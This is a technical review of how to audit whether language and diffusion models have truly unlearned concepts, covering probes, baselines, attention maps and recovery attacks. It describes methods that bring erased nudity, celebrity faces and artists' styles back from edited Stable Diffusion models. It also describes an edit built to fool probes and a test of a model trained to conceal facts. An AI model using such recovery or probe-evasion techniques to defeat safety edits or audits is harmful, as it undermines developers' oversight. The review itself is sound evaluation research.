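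| Property | Most common label | Probe accuracy | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 13.2 | 89.5 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Named entities | 86.1 | 93.5 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

A probe could find the start of a phrase quite reliably, but removing this information lowered BERT's accuracy at guessing hidden words by less than one percentage point. Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much the model relied on a property, though six is a small number.

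A probe can find information that a model holds but doesn't use. This matters less for an audit than for explaining a prediction, because a suppressed concept is that kind of information, and an audit should detect it. But the auditor still doesn't know whether anyone could get the model to use the concept.

Reisizadeh and colleagues prove that a probe can read information that has no effect on a language model's output. The model's last step multiplies the final vector by a matrix $W$ to give every word in the vocabulary a score, then applies softmax. Suppose moving the final vector along some direction $v$ changes every word's score by the same amount. Softmax cancels equal changes, so the output stays the same however far the vector moves. A probe could still easily read information stored along $v$. The proof does not show that ordinary unlearning produces this result.

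### Correlated features

A probe may also succeed by detecting something that tends to occur with the concept, rather than the concept itself. For example, a probe for Van Gogh may rely on brushwork that he shared with other painters.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe can use a correlated feature even when the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. Suppose each activation has two numbers, one for the concept and one for a correlated feature, and the hardest cases to separate are $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. A boundary based on the concept alone is 1 unit from each point, while one that uses both numbers equally is about 1.41 units away. Many training methods tend toward the boundary with the most room on either side, which here uses the correlated feature.

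Kumar and colleagues also found a fault in amnesic probing. They trained classifiers that didn't use a certain concept, then repeatedly removed the directions that a probe for the concept had found. This should have made no difference, but in several tests the classifiers' accuracy fell to chance because the probe's directions included features they needed. A fall in accuracy after removal therefore doesn't prove that the model used the concept. The result for phrase boundaries is safer because this fault would have lowered BERT's accuracy, which didn't fall.

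Correlated features can also make a probe fail on new data. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), a probe for harmful requests to a Gemma model was 99.6 per cent accurate on data like its training set, but only 29.5 and 34.2 per cent on two other collections of harmful requests. It had probably learned the wording of its training set.

### Why a probe needs a model that never saw the data

The best protection against most of these errors is to run the same probe on a model that never learned the concept. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) did this in *Erased, but Not Gone* with image classifiers made to forget one of ten classes. They trained a linear probe on each classifier's activations, using the original labels. The probe recognised 98 per cent of the erased class's images in the original classifier and 45 per cent in one trained without that class. Chance is about 10 per cent, so an auditor who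 expected a forgotten class to score at chance would have wrongly concluded that the classifier trained without the class had learned it.

Four of the edited classifiers no longer predicted the erased class, but the probe still recognised 70 to 83 per cent of its images. This is well above the baseline of models trained without the class, which is convincing evidence that the edits left something behind. After another edit, SCRUB, the probe recognised 46 per cent, almost the same as the baseline. But matching the baseline on one probe doesn't make two models equivalent. On a measure of how similarly two models arrange the images, SCRUB scored 0.52 against the baseline models, whereas they averaged 0.80 against one another.

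Membership probes most need comparison with a baseline classifier that uses only the text, not the model, because the forgotten texts may differ from the others in topic, date or wording. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) showed that, on common benchmarks, simple classifiers of this kind could distinguish a model's training texts from other texts better than published attacks on the model could.

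*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) cites a published probe that scored 69.8 (where 50 is guessing) when the two sets of texts came from different periods. When both sets came from the same dataset, it scored 54.0 and 51.9, though those models had seen the test texts just once or twice. According to Braun, the cleanest solution is to split one set of texts at random before training and withhold half. When that isn't possible, an auditor can follow *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) and repeat the test on a model with entirely different training data. Only accuracy above that model's counts as evidence.

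Subtracting a baseline adds uncertainty. One of Braun's tests seemed significant, with a p-value of 0.0075, until he accounted for the uncertainty in the baseline, which raised the p-value to 0.0745.

By this standard, the TOFU results from Goel and colleagues hold up fairly well. If the wording of the questions had revealed which ones were about the forgotten authors, both the original model and the one trained without those authors would have encoded the difference. The two models shared only 0.002 bits of this information, so wording can't explain much. Goel and colleagues don't report this baseline for the news articles and Harry Potter books they also tested.

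In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) made a similar comparison on a tiny language model that had memorised nine short strings. They trained it to imitate another model that had never memorised them. Afterwards it almost never recited the strings, but a probe on its activations still separated their opening words from similar ones with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with at most 66 per cent in the model it had imitated.

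They also tried random weights, as in sanity checks on saliency maps. They measured how much better a probe separates memorised texts from paraphrases than it separates two sets of paraphrases. A randomly initialised model with 70 million parameters scored 0.19 on average, compared with 0.32 for the trained version. More than half of the apparent signal was therefore present without training the model, although the trained model scored clearly higher in the deeper layers.

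### When accuracy falls below chance

Rupa and Andy also designed an edit, probe-geometry alignment, that targets the probe itself. It uses pairs of texts, one that the model has memorised, such as the MIT software licence, and a paraphrase that it hasn't. At each chosen layer, a probe finds the direction $\hat w$ that best separates the two groups. Training then reduces

$$\big(\hat w\cdot(x_{\text{memorised}}-x_{\text{paraphrase}})\big)^2$$

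averaged over the pairs, and finds a new direction every few steps. The aim is to make the two groups look the same to a probe while changing little else.

After this edit, they trained new probes, each time leaving out one pair of texts for testing. At the deepest layer of a 70-million-parameter model, the probes put every left-out text in the wrong class. An attacker could reverse each answer and be right every time, so an auditor who reported complete erasure because the accuracy was 0 would be wrong.

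A less extreme case shows the arithmetic. Suppose 100 of 200 test texts are memorised and a probe classifies only 10 of the 200 correctly, for an accuracy of 5 per cent. If we swap its two labels, it gets the other 190 right, for an accuracy of 95 per cent. A probe with no information would score close to 50 per cent either way. The score to report is therefore

$$\max(\text{acc},\,1-\text{acc})$$

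In a separate test on GPT-2 Medium, a raw accuracy of 0.061 became 0.939 after this correction.

The corrected score can't fall below 0.5, so chance alone raises its average above 0.5. According to Rupa and Andy, a probe with no information averages 0.656 on seven pairs of texts and 0.572 on thirty. An auditor should shuffle the labels many times and compare the real score with the scores that result. With so few texts, even a high score can be due to chance. On the 70-million-parameter model, the best score over five layers reached 0.929 in about 1 in 20 shuffles.

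Leaving out one pair at a time can also reverse scores by itself. Suppose the memorised text differs from its paraphrase by 1, 1 and −2 in three pairs, so the average difference is zero. If we leave out the third pair, the other two average 1, which wrongly predicts a higher value for the memorised text in the third. If we leave out either of the others, the remaining two average −0.5, and the prediction is wrong again. Raw accuracy is 0 and corrected accuracy is 100 per cent, although the two groups have the same average. An edit that pushes these differences towards zero might create this pattern, so the corrected score could overstate what survived. Testing the probe on memorised texts that weren't used in the edit would help to show whether it does. Either way, an accuracy far below chance isn't evidence of erasure.

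### How probes compare with attention

| | Attention statistics | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| What they measure | How much weight a token receives | Whether a classifier can predict a property from the activations |
| Why they may wrongly suggest the concept remains | The model attends to the word in order to suppress it | The probe learned the task, used a correlated feature or detected a mark left by the edit |
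| Why they may wrongly suggest it is gone | Other tokens carry the concept | The probe was too simple, looked in the wrong place or had its labels reversed |
| Does a negative result mean absence? | No | No, but it is better evidence if the probe has passed tests on known cases |

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) uses a probe-like method to measure from a model's internals whether it recognises a fact. In a model trained to hide its knowledge, recognition was 0.85 for the concealed facts and 0.30 for facts the model didn't know. When the researchers used RMU to make a Gemma model unlearn facts, recognition of those facts fell from 0.85 to 0.39, close to the 0.35 for unknown facts. The method therefore distinguished concealment from something that looked much more like removal.

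But RMU also shows why a negative probe result is limited evidence. It left the least residual information in the tests by Goel and colleagues, and earlier linear probes had found little hazardous knowledge after it. Reisizadeh and colleagues, however, recovered substantial hazardous content from a different RMU-edited model, using probes that generate answers. These probes may have learned some of that content in their own training, but the linear probes may also have missed it. We can't tell how much each possibility explains the difference until someone runs the answer-generating probes on a model that never learned the material.

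If an auditor gives an edited image model a half-finished picture of a horse, a probe may detect the horse from the picture itself, even if the edit removed the concept. The auditor therefore needs the comparison with a model that never learned the concept.

When a probe clearly beats that baseline, it's better evidence that an edit left something behind than any attention map is. It still doesn't show that the model can produce the concept. To test that, researchers have to change the inputs, weights or activations and see whether the concept comes back. For instance, they can change activations using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks them into separate features.

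## Do edited models that look clean still produce the concept?

In a recovery test, researchers may change the model's text vectors, starting noise or activations. Changes that guide the model too strongly can introduce the concept themselves, so its appearance in a picture does not by itself show that the edited model retained it.

### What an edit can avoid or destroy

The distinction between avoidance and destruction is easier to state in terms of probabilities. Write $x$ for a picture and $c$ for a prompt. By Bayes' rule,

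$$\log p(x\mid c)=\log p(x)+\log p(c\mid x)-\log p(c)$$

The term $p(x)$ is how likely the model is to draw such a picture with no prompt, and $p(c\mid x)$ is how well the picture fits the prompt. The last term doesn't depend on the picture. An edit that avoids Van Gogh changes the second term, so that his name no longer steers the model towards his paintings, but they stay as likely as before without a prompt. Lu and colleagues, who proposed the distinction, describe destruction as lowering $p(x)$. His name may then still steer the model towards his paintings, but because they are now unlikely, the model produces something similar instead.

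A cross-attention map of the concept's name is mostly about the second term. It can't show whether $p(x)$ has fallen.

If this account is right, a model whose concept was destroyed should draw the same neighbouring concept every time, while a model that avoids the concept should draw a variety of pictures. Lu and colleagues found roughly this pattern. Models edited with gradient ascent usually settled on one substitute, as did those edited with task vectors, a method that trains a copy of the model to draw more of the concept and then moves the original weights the opposite way. The two versions of ESD gave more varied pictures. But UCE can send a name to a fixed substitute without destroying the concept, and Lu and colleagues accept that avoidance can also produce consistent replacements, so their recovery tests are better evidence.

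### Changing the text, the noise or the half-finished image

Lu and colleagues tested seven edits of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on ten objects, including a church, a parachute and a golf ball, and on three artists' styles. The table shows how often a classifier found the erased concept. The classifier found the concept in 78.0 per cent of the unedited model's pictures.

| Edit | Ordinary prompt | Learned text vector | Searched prompt | Half-finished image | Classifier steering plus noise | Unrelated concepts |
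|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 62.1 | 75.6 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 54.8 | 73.3 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 45.4 | 36.7 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 36.9 | – | 70.4 |
| Task vectors | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 6.1 | 35.1 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 21.2 | 20.3 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 52.2 |

All seven edits look clean under ordinary prompts. With a learned text vector, the model edited with UCE produces the concept almost as often as the unedited model does. The published version of the study keeps these figures from the preprint and adds a test with classifier steering. In this test, Lu and colleagues push generation towards the concept with a small classifier trained to recognise it in half-finished images.

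The last column shows how often the edited model still draws other things correctly. Gradient ascent and STEREO prevent the concept from reappearing in most of the tests, but they also lower this rate the most.

Gradient ascent is also a rough control. The same search for a text vector that brought UCE back to 71.2 per cent left gradient ascent at 0.6 per cent. A learned vector therefore can't make every network draw the concept, and UCE's result must depend on something in the edited model. General damage doesn't fully explain gradient ascent's low score, since that model still draws about half of the unrelated concepts. But the control is too favourable to the test, because gradient ascent trains the model against pictures of the concept, which could make them less likely than in a model never trained on any. A model that never learned the concept might therefore score higher than 0.6 per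 cent.

In the test with half-finished images, the original model ran the first 10 of 50 denoising steps, and the edited model ran the rest with the ordinary prompt. Even when the original model ran only 5 steps, models edited with UCE produced the concept in 42.7 per cent of cases, and those edited with RECE did so in 36.5 per cent. The early steps fix much of an image's layout, so they help the edited model considerably. But with the same help, the model edited with gradient ascent produced the concept in 1.1 per cent of cases.

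Adding random noise is in principle the cleanest of these tests, because the noise gives the model no information about the concept. Lu and colleagues report that a standard sampler without fresh noise almost never produced the erased concepts. A common sampler that adds fresh noise at each step produced them in 13.0 per cent of pictures for ESD-u, 16.9 per cent for UCE and 20.4 per cent for ESD-x. When they raised the noise above its normal range, the figures rose to 27.7, 21.9 and 30.7 per cent. An edit can therefore look clean only because the developer checked it with one particular sampler.

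However, the test with extra noise runs several times and keeps the picture that best matches the concept, which raises the rate. When another group allowed one attempt per prompt, on different concepts and a partly different set of edits, the concept appeared in only 4 per cent of pictures. The rates for UCE and ESD are still well above those for gradient ascent (2.7 per cent) and STEREO (1.1 per cent), which give some idea of how often keeping the best picture succeeds by luck.

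Filling in a masked picture was less informative because the classifier scored the whole picture, including the part that already showed the concept. The edited models' scores ranged from 61.7 per cent, for gradient ascent, to 69.1 per cent. A similarity score for the filled-in region alone separates the edits better: 29.5 for the unedited model, 26.9 for UCE and 22.7 for STEREO. The task-vector model, which resists learned text vectors, could still fill in a recognisable *Starry Night*.

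### The edit that attention favoured

RECE is one of the few methods for which attention can be compared with recovery. Saha and colleagues took its compact attention and low target accuracy as a sign of "effective erasure without affecting attention localization". But when Lu and colleagues tested RECE, a learned text vector brought the erased concepts back in 58.2 per cent of pictures.

The two findings don't directly contradict each other. Saha and colleagues show maps for objects such as a horse and a couch, which Lu and colleagues didn't erase, and RECE may work better on some concepts than on others. Saha and colleagues also measured success with prompts, and RECE does well on that measure. A search for adversarial wording recovered the concept in 7.2 per cent of pictures from RECE, compared with 26.8 per cent from UCE.

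RECE's advantage over UCE is much smaller when the researchers learn a text vector directly instead of finding words for it (58.2 per cent against 71.2), and it's also small for half-finished images. That makes sense, because RECE changes only the matrices that process the text. Compact attention to the word "horse" may be a fair sign that those matrices now treat the word consistently, but it's weak evidence about the rest of the network.

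### Adding directions from the original model

Another kind of test changes the model's activations and keeps the prompt and starting noise the same. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one called SAE-Audit, named after the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few features. Each feature is a direction in activation space, and many respond to something a person can recognise.

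Shi and colleagues trained the autoencoders only on the original model. They then compared its responses to pairs of prompts that differed in one respect, such as a cat and a dog in the same scene, and did the same for the edited model. They looked for features that separated cats from dogs in the original but did so much less after the edit. With $w_i$ for the direction of feature $i$ and $\mu_i$ for the average difference it showed in the original, the audit combines the chosen features into a single direction and adds it to the edited model's activation $h$:

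$$h'=h+\alpha\sum_i\mu_i w_i$$

Here $\alpha$ is the strength, and the formula leaves out a rescaling of the activations. The added direction is the same at every image position, at every step and for every prompt. The edited weights don't change.

As a control, the researchers applied the same numbers $\mu_i$ to randomly chosen features. They also tried directions from a different concept. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a detector found the erased concept, averaged over six erasure methods and thirteen concepts. It excludes cases where the edit had already failed under an ordinary prompt, so every figure for the edited models would be zero without an intervention.

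| | Objects | Nudity | Artists' styles | Copyrighted characters and logos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100 | 91 | 71 | 94 |
| Edited model, concept's own direction | 68 | 66 | 24 | 17 |
| Edited model, another concept's direction | 4 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Edited model, random direction | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The effect is specific to the concept, since disturbing the activations in a random direction rarely brings the concept back. Shi and colleagues count a concept as recovered if disturbing the activations in its own direction brings it back more often than a random direction does, by at least 20 percentage points, and the difference passes a statistical test. Of the 78 combinations of method and concept, 67 had enough usable cases. Among these, the concept was recovered in 26 of 28 combinations for objects and nudity, but in only 14 of 39 for styles and copyrighted material.

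Those counts are too generous, because Shi and colleagues ran two versions of the audit, which chose the layers to change in different ways, and counted a recovery if either version succeeded on the test pictures. One version alone recovered 37 of the 67 combinations and the other 22. They call this part exploratory for that reason, and they ran a new test with the settings fixed in advance. For cats erased with UCE, the concept's direction worked in 7 of 48 pictures and the random one in none. The difference is unlikely to be luck, but 15 per cent is far below the 76 per cent the main experiment found for the same edit and concept. In a small trial on FLUX, the concept's direction worked in 11 of 48 pictures and the random one in 8, a difference that could easily be chance.

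The detector can also accept pictures that don't properly show the concept. Some pictures had cat fur but no cat. After four of the edits, the bicycle direction filled the picture with repeated bicycle frames, which replaced the person described in the prompt. All five recovered styles were Seurat's, and a check on two of them found that the detector's result depended on whether pointillism, the technique of painting in dots, was available as a competing label. People did recognise real recoveries, though. In a sample of cat pictures, three raters found a recognisable cat in the right scene in 10 of 20 pictures made with the cat direction and 1 of 20 made with a random one.

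A style's failure to return does not show that the edit removed it, because recovery depends partly on the direction the researchers tried. When Shi and colleagues added the plain average difference between the two sets of activations, without choosing features first, the detection rate for styles rose from 24 to 37 per cent. This brought back the brushwork of Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner, which the chosen features had mostly failed to restore. For objects, the plain average did much worse than the chosen features.

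Five of the six methods change only the cross-attention matrices. The layers that work on the image alone are the same as in the original, so it isn't surprising that they can still turn a "cat" signal into a cat. The sixth method, ESD-u, edits the other layers. Both failures to recover an object were with ESD-u, where cats came back in 10 per cent of pictures and fire hydrants in 18 per cent. But bicycles still came back in every picture and trucks in 79 per cent. Editing the layers outside cross-attention may help, but it doesn't reliably prevent recovery.

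### No text at all

*TINA+* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests the edited model using an empty prompt throughout. It starts with a picture of the erased concept and traces the model's denoising process backwards to find starting noise that should lead to that picture, a method called inversion. It then runs the edited model forwards from that noise, and a classifier checks the result.

If the concept comes back, it has done so by a route that no attention map of its name covers.

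The table compares this test with the most successful of five prompt-based attacks, which is the prompt search that Lu and colleagues used. The figures are percentages of pictures in which a classifier found the concept. For each concept, the averages cover eight of the study's twelve erasure methods.

| | Searched prompt, average | No text, average | Searched prompt, STEREO | No text, STEREO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
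| Nudity | 57.5 | 91.7 | 25.4 | 97.5 |
| Van Gogh | 46.9 | 66.8 | 0.0 | 46.0 |
| Church | 49.8 | 89.5 | 10.0 | 78.0 |
| Tench (a fish) | 32.3 | 75.0 | 2.0 | 66.0 |

RECE, which resisted prompt searches fairly well in the tests by Lu and colleagues, produced nudity in 93.2 per cent of cases. *Forget-Me-Not*, which trains attention to the concept's name towards zero, produced it in every case, although prompt searches recovered it nearly as often. For three celebrities erased with STEREO, all five prompt-based attacks failed completely, but the text-free test recovered the right face in 94, 46 and 64 per cent of cases. The text-free test also recovered parachutes in 42 of 50 cases from PixArt, a diffusion transformer edited with ESD.

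Xiang and colleagues conclude that erasure often cuts the link between text and image but leaves the visual knowledge in place. That may well be true, but they also found a serious problem with this kind of evidence.

### A network that had learned nothing

They ran inversion on a U-Net with random weights, which contains no information about Van Gogh or Taylor Swift. Standard inversion still "recovered" Van Gogh's style in 48 per cent of cases and Taylor Swift's face in 86 per cent. The group's own earlier method, TINA, searches for the starting noise more accurately, which raised these false-alarm rates to 60 and 88 per cent.

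A simple case shows how this can happen. Write $z_0$ for the compressed picture and $\bar\alpha_T$ for the small fraction of the signal's power that remains after the last of $T$ noising steps. Suppose a random network's predictions are close to zero. Each backward step then only shrinks the picture, and the supposed starting noise is

$$z_T\approx\sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}\,z_0$$

This is a faint copy of the picture. Running the model forwards scales it back up at every step, so the face returns even though the network contributed nothing.

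The measurements that Xiang and colleagues report fit this explanation. When a diffusion model adds noise in the ordinary way, the average squared length of the vector at step $t$ should be

$$\bar\alpha_t\lVert z_0\rVert^2+(1-\bar\alpha_t)D$$

where $D$ is the number of values in the vector. The length should thus move steadily from that of the picture to that of pure noise, which is greater. In the random network it fell instead. TINA+ penalises any path on which the squared length drops far below the expected value, and it starts the inversion from a picture that already has some noise in it. With both changes, the random network no longer recovered either concept in any of the 50 cases. The noisy start alone wasn't enough, since it left false recoveries at 28 and 60 per cent.

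The main evidence in earlier inversion results was a recognisable picture, but a random network can also produce one. The earlier conclusions may still be right, because an edited Stable Diffusion is very different from a random network. But a high recovery rate is weak evidence without a control.

### The many memories of a church

Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, had anticipated part of this problem. They inverted pictures of six concepts in models edited with nine methods, and required both a good reconstruction and starting noise that the model could plausibly have drawn at random. Unlike Xiang and colleagues, they gave the model a caption during inversion.

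The likelihood test compared noise found for erased pictures with noise found for ordinary photographs. It measured how far each set was from true random noise, then divided the distance for erased pictures by the distance for ordinary photographs. A ratio of 1 means that erased pictures are about as accessible as any others, and a high ratio means that the edit has made them inaccessible. The highest ratio was 2.49, for parachutes under ESD, and even there the two sets overlapped considerably. Many of the edited models had about the same ratio as the unedited one.

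Rusanovsky and colleagues also found at least ten clearly different starting points for the same picture. If that holds in general, an edit that blocks one starting point leaves many others, and they suggest that full erasure may be intractable.

The likelihood check is weaker than it sounds. For random noise of the kind these models use,

$$-\log p(z)=\frac{D}{2}\log 2\pi+\frac12\lVert z\rVert^2$$

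so likelihood depends only on the vector's length. Two vectors of equal length are equally likely, even if one is patternless and the other encodes a church. It's also nearly the same quantity that TINA+ monitors, except that TINA+ follows it along the whole path and this check looks only at the end.

Dividing by the result for ordinary photographs could also make a random network look like a model that retains the concept of a church. A random network doesn't distinguish churches from kitchens, so the noise found for each should collapse in the same way. Both distances would be large, and their ratio would probably be close to 1, which on this scale indicates that the concept remains. A random-network control would show whether this happens.

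Rusanovsky and colleagues cut a photograph of a church into small patches, shuffled them, inverted the result, regenerated it and put the patches back in order. A classifier's confidence that the picture showed a church fell from 0.99 to about 0.0001, but a looser measure of similarity to the word "church" fell by only 10 per cent. They address the worry that inversion is too powerful for this purpose by pointing out that the likelihood was lower for the shuffled picture, and their figures support this. With $D=16{,}384$, random noise has a negative log-likelihood of about 23,250, with a standard deviation of about 90. The noise for the real church scored 23,050, about two standard deviations below the average, and the noise for the shuffled one scored 23,890, about seven above. The likelihood check can therefore detect a picture that no good model would generate, but this test doesn't show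 whether it would detect a natural picture of something the model had never learned.

### When the test supplies the concept

TINA+ has the same limitation. A random network is an extreme control because it can't draw anything. The relevant comparison is a competent model that has learned about everything except churches. Image editors routinely invert photographs of particular people and rooms that the model has never seen, and reconstruct them with good accuracy. A model that never learned about churches might well reconstruct one from the right starting noise, just as it would any other arrangement of stone, sky and windows.

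In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the starting noise has room for the picture because it consists of 16,384 numbers, as many as the compressed picture. The results for churches are also suspiciously uniform. Seven of the eight edits scored between 90 and 94 per cent, although a prompt search had recovered churches from one of these seven in 98 per cent of cases and from another in 4 per cent. All seven may have left the visual knowledge almost untouched, but we would also expect similar scores if the test mainly measured the general ability to reconstruct pictures, which all seven edits were designed to preserve.

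Xiang and colleagues also offer some evidence from inside the models. When they ran the recovered noise for four concepts through edited models and plotted the activations, the concepts formed separate clusters, while the noise itself showed little separation. However, each concept's noise went through a different model, the one from which ESD had erased that concept, so the activations might differ because the models differ. Even a model with no concept of a tench could also respond differently to pictures of fish and pictures of churches.

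An easy way to test the objection is to run inversion on things the model never saw in training. Stable Diffusion 1.4 dates from 2022, so its training data can't include a product or cartoon character that first appeared later. If inversion recovers such things as often as it recovers erased concepts, the recovery rate isn't evidence of stored knowledge. A much lower rate for the new things would greatly strengthen the case made by Xiang and colleagues. The new examples should look about as unusual as the erased ones, because a novel logo may be easier to reconstruct than a face.

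Rusanovsky and colleagues avoid some of this difficulty by defining a model as remembering a picture if it can generate it with reasonable likelihood, whether the ability comes from training examples or from generalisation. This definition is sensible for studying what a model can be made to draw. However, a model that had never learned a concept could also count as remembering it, so the results don't show that an edit failed to remove something. They also reveal little about misuse, because a person must already have the forbidden picture to find the noise.

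The direction in SAE-Audit supplies less information. It is the same for every prompt and seed, so it can't contain a particular picture. When it produces cats in different scenes, the pose and lighting must come from the edited model. But the direction still carries information about cats. Shi and colleagues found that the direction could produce the concept even when the prompt didn't mention it, and they say the model may be building the concept from what the test supplied.

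The usual control, a model trained separately without cats, doesn't work well here because its internal directions would differ from the original's. The original's cat direction would probably fail in it whether or not the objection was right. One solution would be to train a small model without cats, save a copy, and then continue training it with cats before erasing them. The saved copy would never have learned cats, and its internal directions should be fairly close to the later model's.

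Light retraining can make a removed concept seem to have survived the edit, because it can teach the model the concept afresh. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) tested UCE and ESD this way and found that erased concepts often returned after very little retraining. A quick return is weak evidence that the concept survived unless a model that never learned it needs noticeably more training to reach the same level.

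*M-ErasureBench* (2025) tested erasure methods against ordinary prompts, learned text vectors and inverted starting noise. Methods that worked against prompts largely failed against the other two. The learned-vector results agree with those of Lu and colleagues, while the inverted-noise results need the same control as in other studies. The benchmark also includes a defence that uses cross-attention to find where the concept is forming in the picture, then disturbs that region. In the hardest inversion test, it reduced the rate at which the concept returned by up to 40 per cent. Attention therefore seems able to locate an erased concept once something else has brought it back, even though a clean-looking map beforehand does not rule out its return.

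The objection hardly applies to UCE and ESD-x, whose erased concepts came back with an ordinary prompt and extra randomness. Learned vectors and half-finished images give the model more help, but models edited with gradient ascent received the same help and still rarely produced the concept. Together, these results are strong evidence that UCE and ESD-x suppress concepts without removing them. The evidence that STEREO does the same depends much more on tests that give the model a lot of help. It scored 1.1 per cent with added noise and 6.3 per cent with a learned vector, but up to 97.5 per cent with inversion. Gradient ascent never exceeded 6.5 per cent in the tests in the table, but it badly damaged other concepts. Neither Xiang and colleagues nor Shi and colleagues tested it, so it's unknown whether the concepts it seems to remove would return in a test without text or one that uses the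 original model's directions.

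## What can an auditor use attention statistics for?

A recovery test that brings a concept back is stronger evidence than any attention map. But an auditor can't try every prompt, text vector and starting point, and has to choose which to test first. Attention statistics are easy to collect and can help show where an edit took effect, which other words it disturbed and what to test next.

### Finding what the edit changed

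An auditor who has both models can subtract one set of parameters from the other to see which matrices the developer edited. *Empty SPACE* (2026) erases concepts by setting parameters in the cross-attention layers to zero, and it reports the share of zeros by layer. After it erased Van Gogh from Stable Diffusion XL, that share was about 10 percentage points higher in the middle of the U-Net than elsewhere. But a large change to a matrix may have little effect for a given prompt. Comparing the two models' attention weights shows which heads and layers respond differently to that prompt, and at which denoising steps.

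Mola and colleagues found that the attention maps for "gas pump" already differed at the first denoising step, and they infer that the modified cross-attention is the "primary driver" of the model's new behaviour. To show this, they would have to change attention alone and check whether the gas pump disappeared.

Attention statistics are more promising for finding side effects. After the six edits that Saha and colleagues tested, CLIP recognised the concepts that should have survived in 53 to 67 per cent of pictures, compared with 92 per cent before. The losses were greatest for concepts close to the erased one. Erasing "blue couch", for instance, also stopped the edited models from drawing a blue chair. An auditor can't generate pictures for every neighbouring word, but can compare the attention maps of hundreds of words at a few denoising steps and then generate pictures for those that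 changed most. No one has tested whether this finds damage faster than picking words at random, so the auditor should also generate pictures for some words whose maps hardly changed.

Some words are poor choices for comparison. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) measured how much erasing one concept reduces a model's ability to draw each of the others. The model got worse at drawing "bell cote" and "oboe" whichever concept was erased. Even before any erasure, it drew them only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with nearly 100 per cent for the other concepts. A change in the attention map for "oboe" would therefore be weak evidence of what the edit targeted.

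Attention maps can also help an auditor choose which recovery test to run first. If attention moves from the concept's name to the end-of-text tokens, the auditor can replace those tokens and see whether the picture changes. If a couch is visible where the word "couch" gets little attention, a test with an empty prompt is worth trying early. The defence in *M-ErasureBench* locates an erased concept with attention maps from the original model rather than the edited one. An auditor could do the same by giving the edited model's half-finished picture to the original model and seeing where that model attends to the concept's name.

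However, an attention map covers only the words in the prompt. When Saha and colleagues erased "vehicle" and then asked for cars, bicycles and other kinds of vehicle, CLIP still detected a vehicle in 92 to 95 per cent of the pictures. A map for "vehicle" could not have revealed this, because the prompts didn't contain that word.

In each of these uses, a suspicious attention pattern leads the auditor to run another test, so a false alarm wastes some time. But if the auditor stops testing because an attention map shows no sign of the concept, the developer may release a model that still contains it.

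### An audit in six steps

1. **Name the claim.** Decide which sense of "removed" is at stake, from suppressed output to a match with a model that never learned about horses. Before looking at any maps, write down which statistic to use, what value counts as clean and what result would count against the claim.
2. **Give both models identical inputs.** Save half-finished pictures from the original model at several denoising steps. Feed each one to both models with the same prompt and step number.
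3. **Record everything.** Save the weights for all tokens in every head and layer, including the start marker and the end-of-text tokens, along with the value-weighted contribution of each token. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the weights alone take up about 1.7 gigabytes per picture over 50 steps, so five or ten steps are more practical.
4. **Run the controls**, such as random weights and equally large edits to unrelated concepts, on the same inputs.
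5. **Intervene on attention** to find out whether the change matters.
6. **Run recovery tests**, whatever the maps show.

The second step removes the main confound, that attention maps depend on the picture. Repeating this step with half-finished pictures from the edited model is also useful, because the original's pictures contain horses and the edited model may never receive such pictures as input in normal use. If the developer edited the text encoder, the auditor should also compare the two U-Nets on identical text vectors. Even then, only the first layer receives the same input in both models. To isolate a later layer, the auditor has to copy its input from one model to the other.

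An appendix to SAE-Audit, by Shi and colleagues, gives an example, though it compares features of the activations rather than attention weights. They compared a model with a copy from which UCE had erased the concept of cats, first letting each generate its own picture and then giving both the original's half-finished picture, step and text vectors. Under each procedure, they chose the ten features at each of three places in the network that best combined a specific response to cats with a loss of that response after the edit. Only 8 of the 30 features were the same under both procedures. Even so, the features chosen from separate runs typically kept only 3 to 13 per cent of their response when both models received identical inputs. An auditor who compared only separate runs would therefore have been right about the edit's overall effect, but would have listed mostly different features from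 those found with identical inputs.

Controls need enough comparison cases. Suppose an auditor ranks four erased words and four comparison words by how much their attention changed. Even if all four erased words come out on top, this would happen by chance 1 time in 70. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, give the general rule for a test that compares $m$ erased items with $n$ others in $K$ models at once. With a significance level of $\alpha$ and the usual correction for multiple tests, it can't reject any model unless

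$$\binom{m+n}{m}\ge\frac{K}{\alpha}$$

For 20 models and a 5 per cent level, the left side must be at least 400. Four erased items and four comparisons give only 70, but four erased items and 16 comparisons give 4,845. In Yang and Yeung's study, the smaller design could not have rejected any of the 820 edited models, while the larger one rejected 498. Adding comparison words takes only a few more runs.

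### Changing attention instead of watching it

If horses return when the edited model uses the original model's attention maps, the edit left the content in place. If the original model stops drawing horses when it uses the edited model's maps, the change in attention is enough to suppress them. The same edit can produce both results. The second swap is the one that would support the claim about the "primary driver", but it also needs a comparison with maps from an unrelated prompt.

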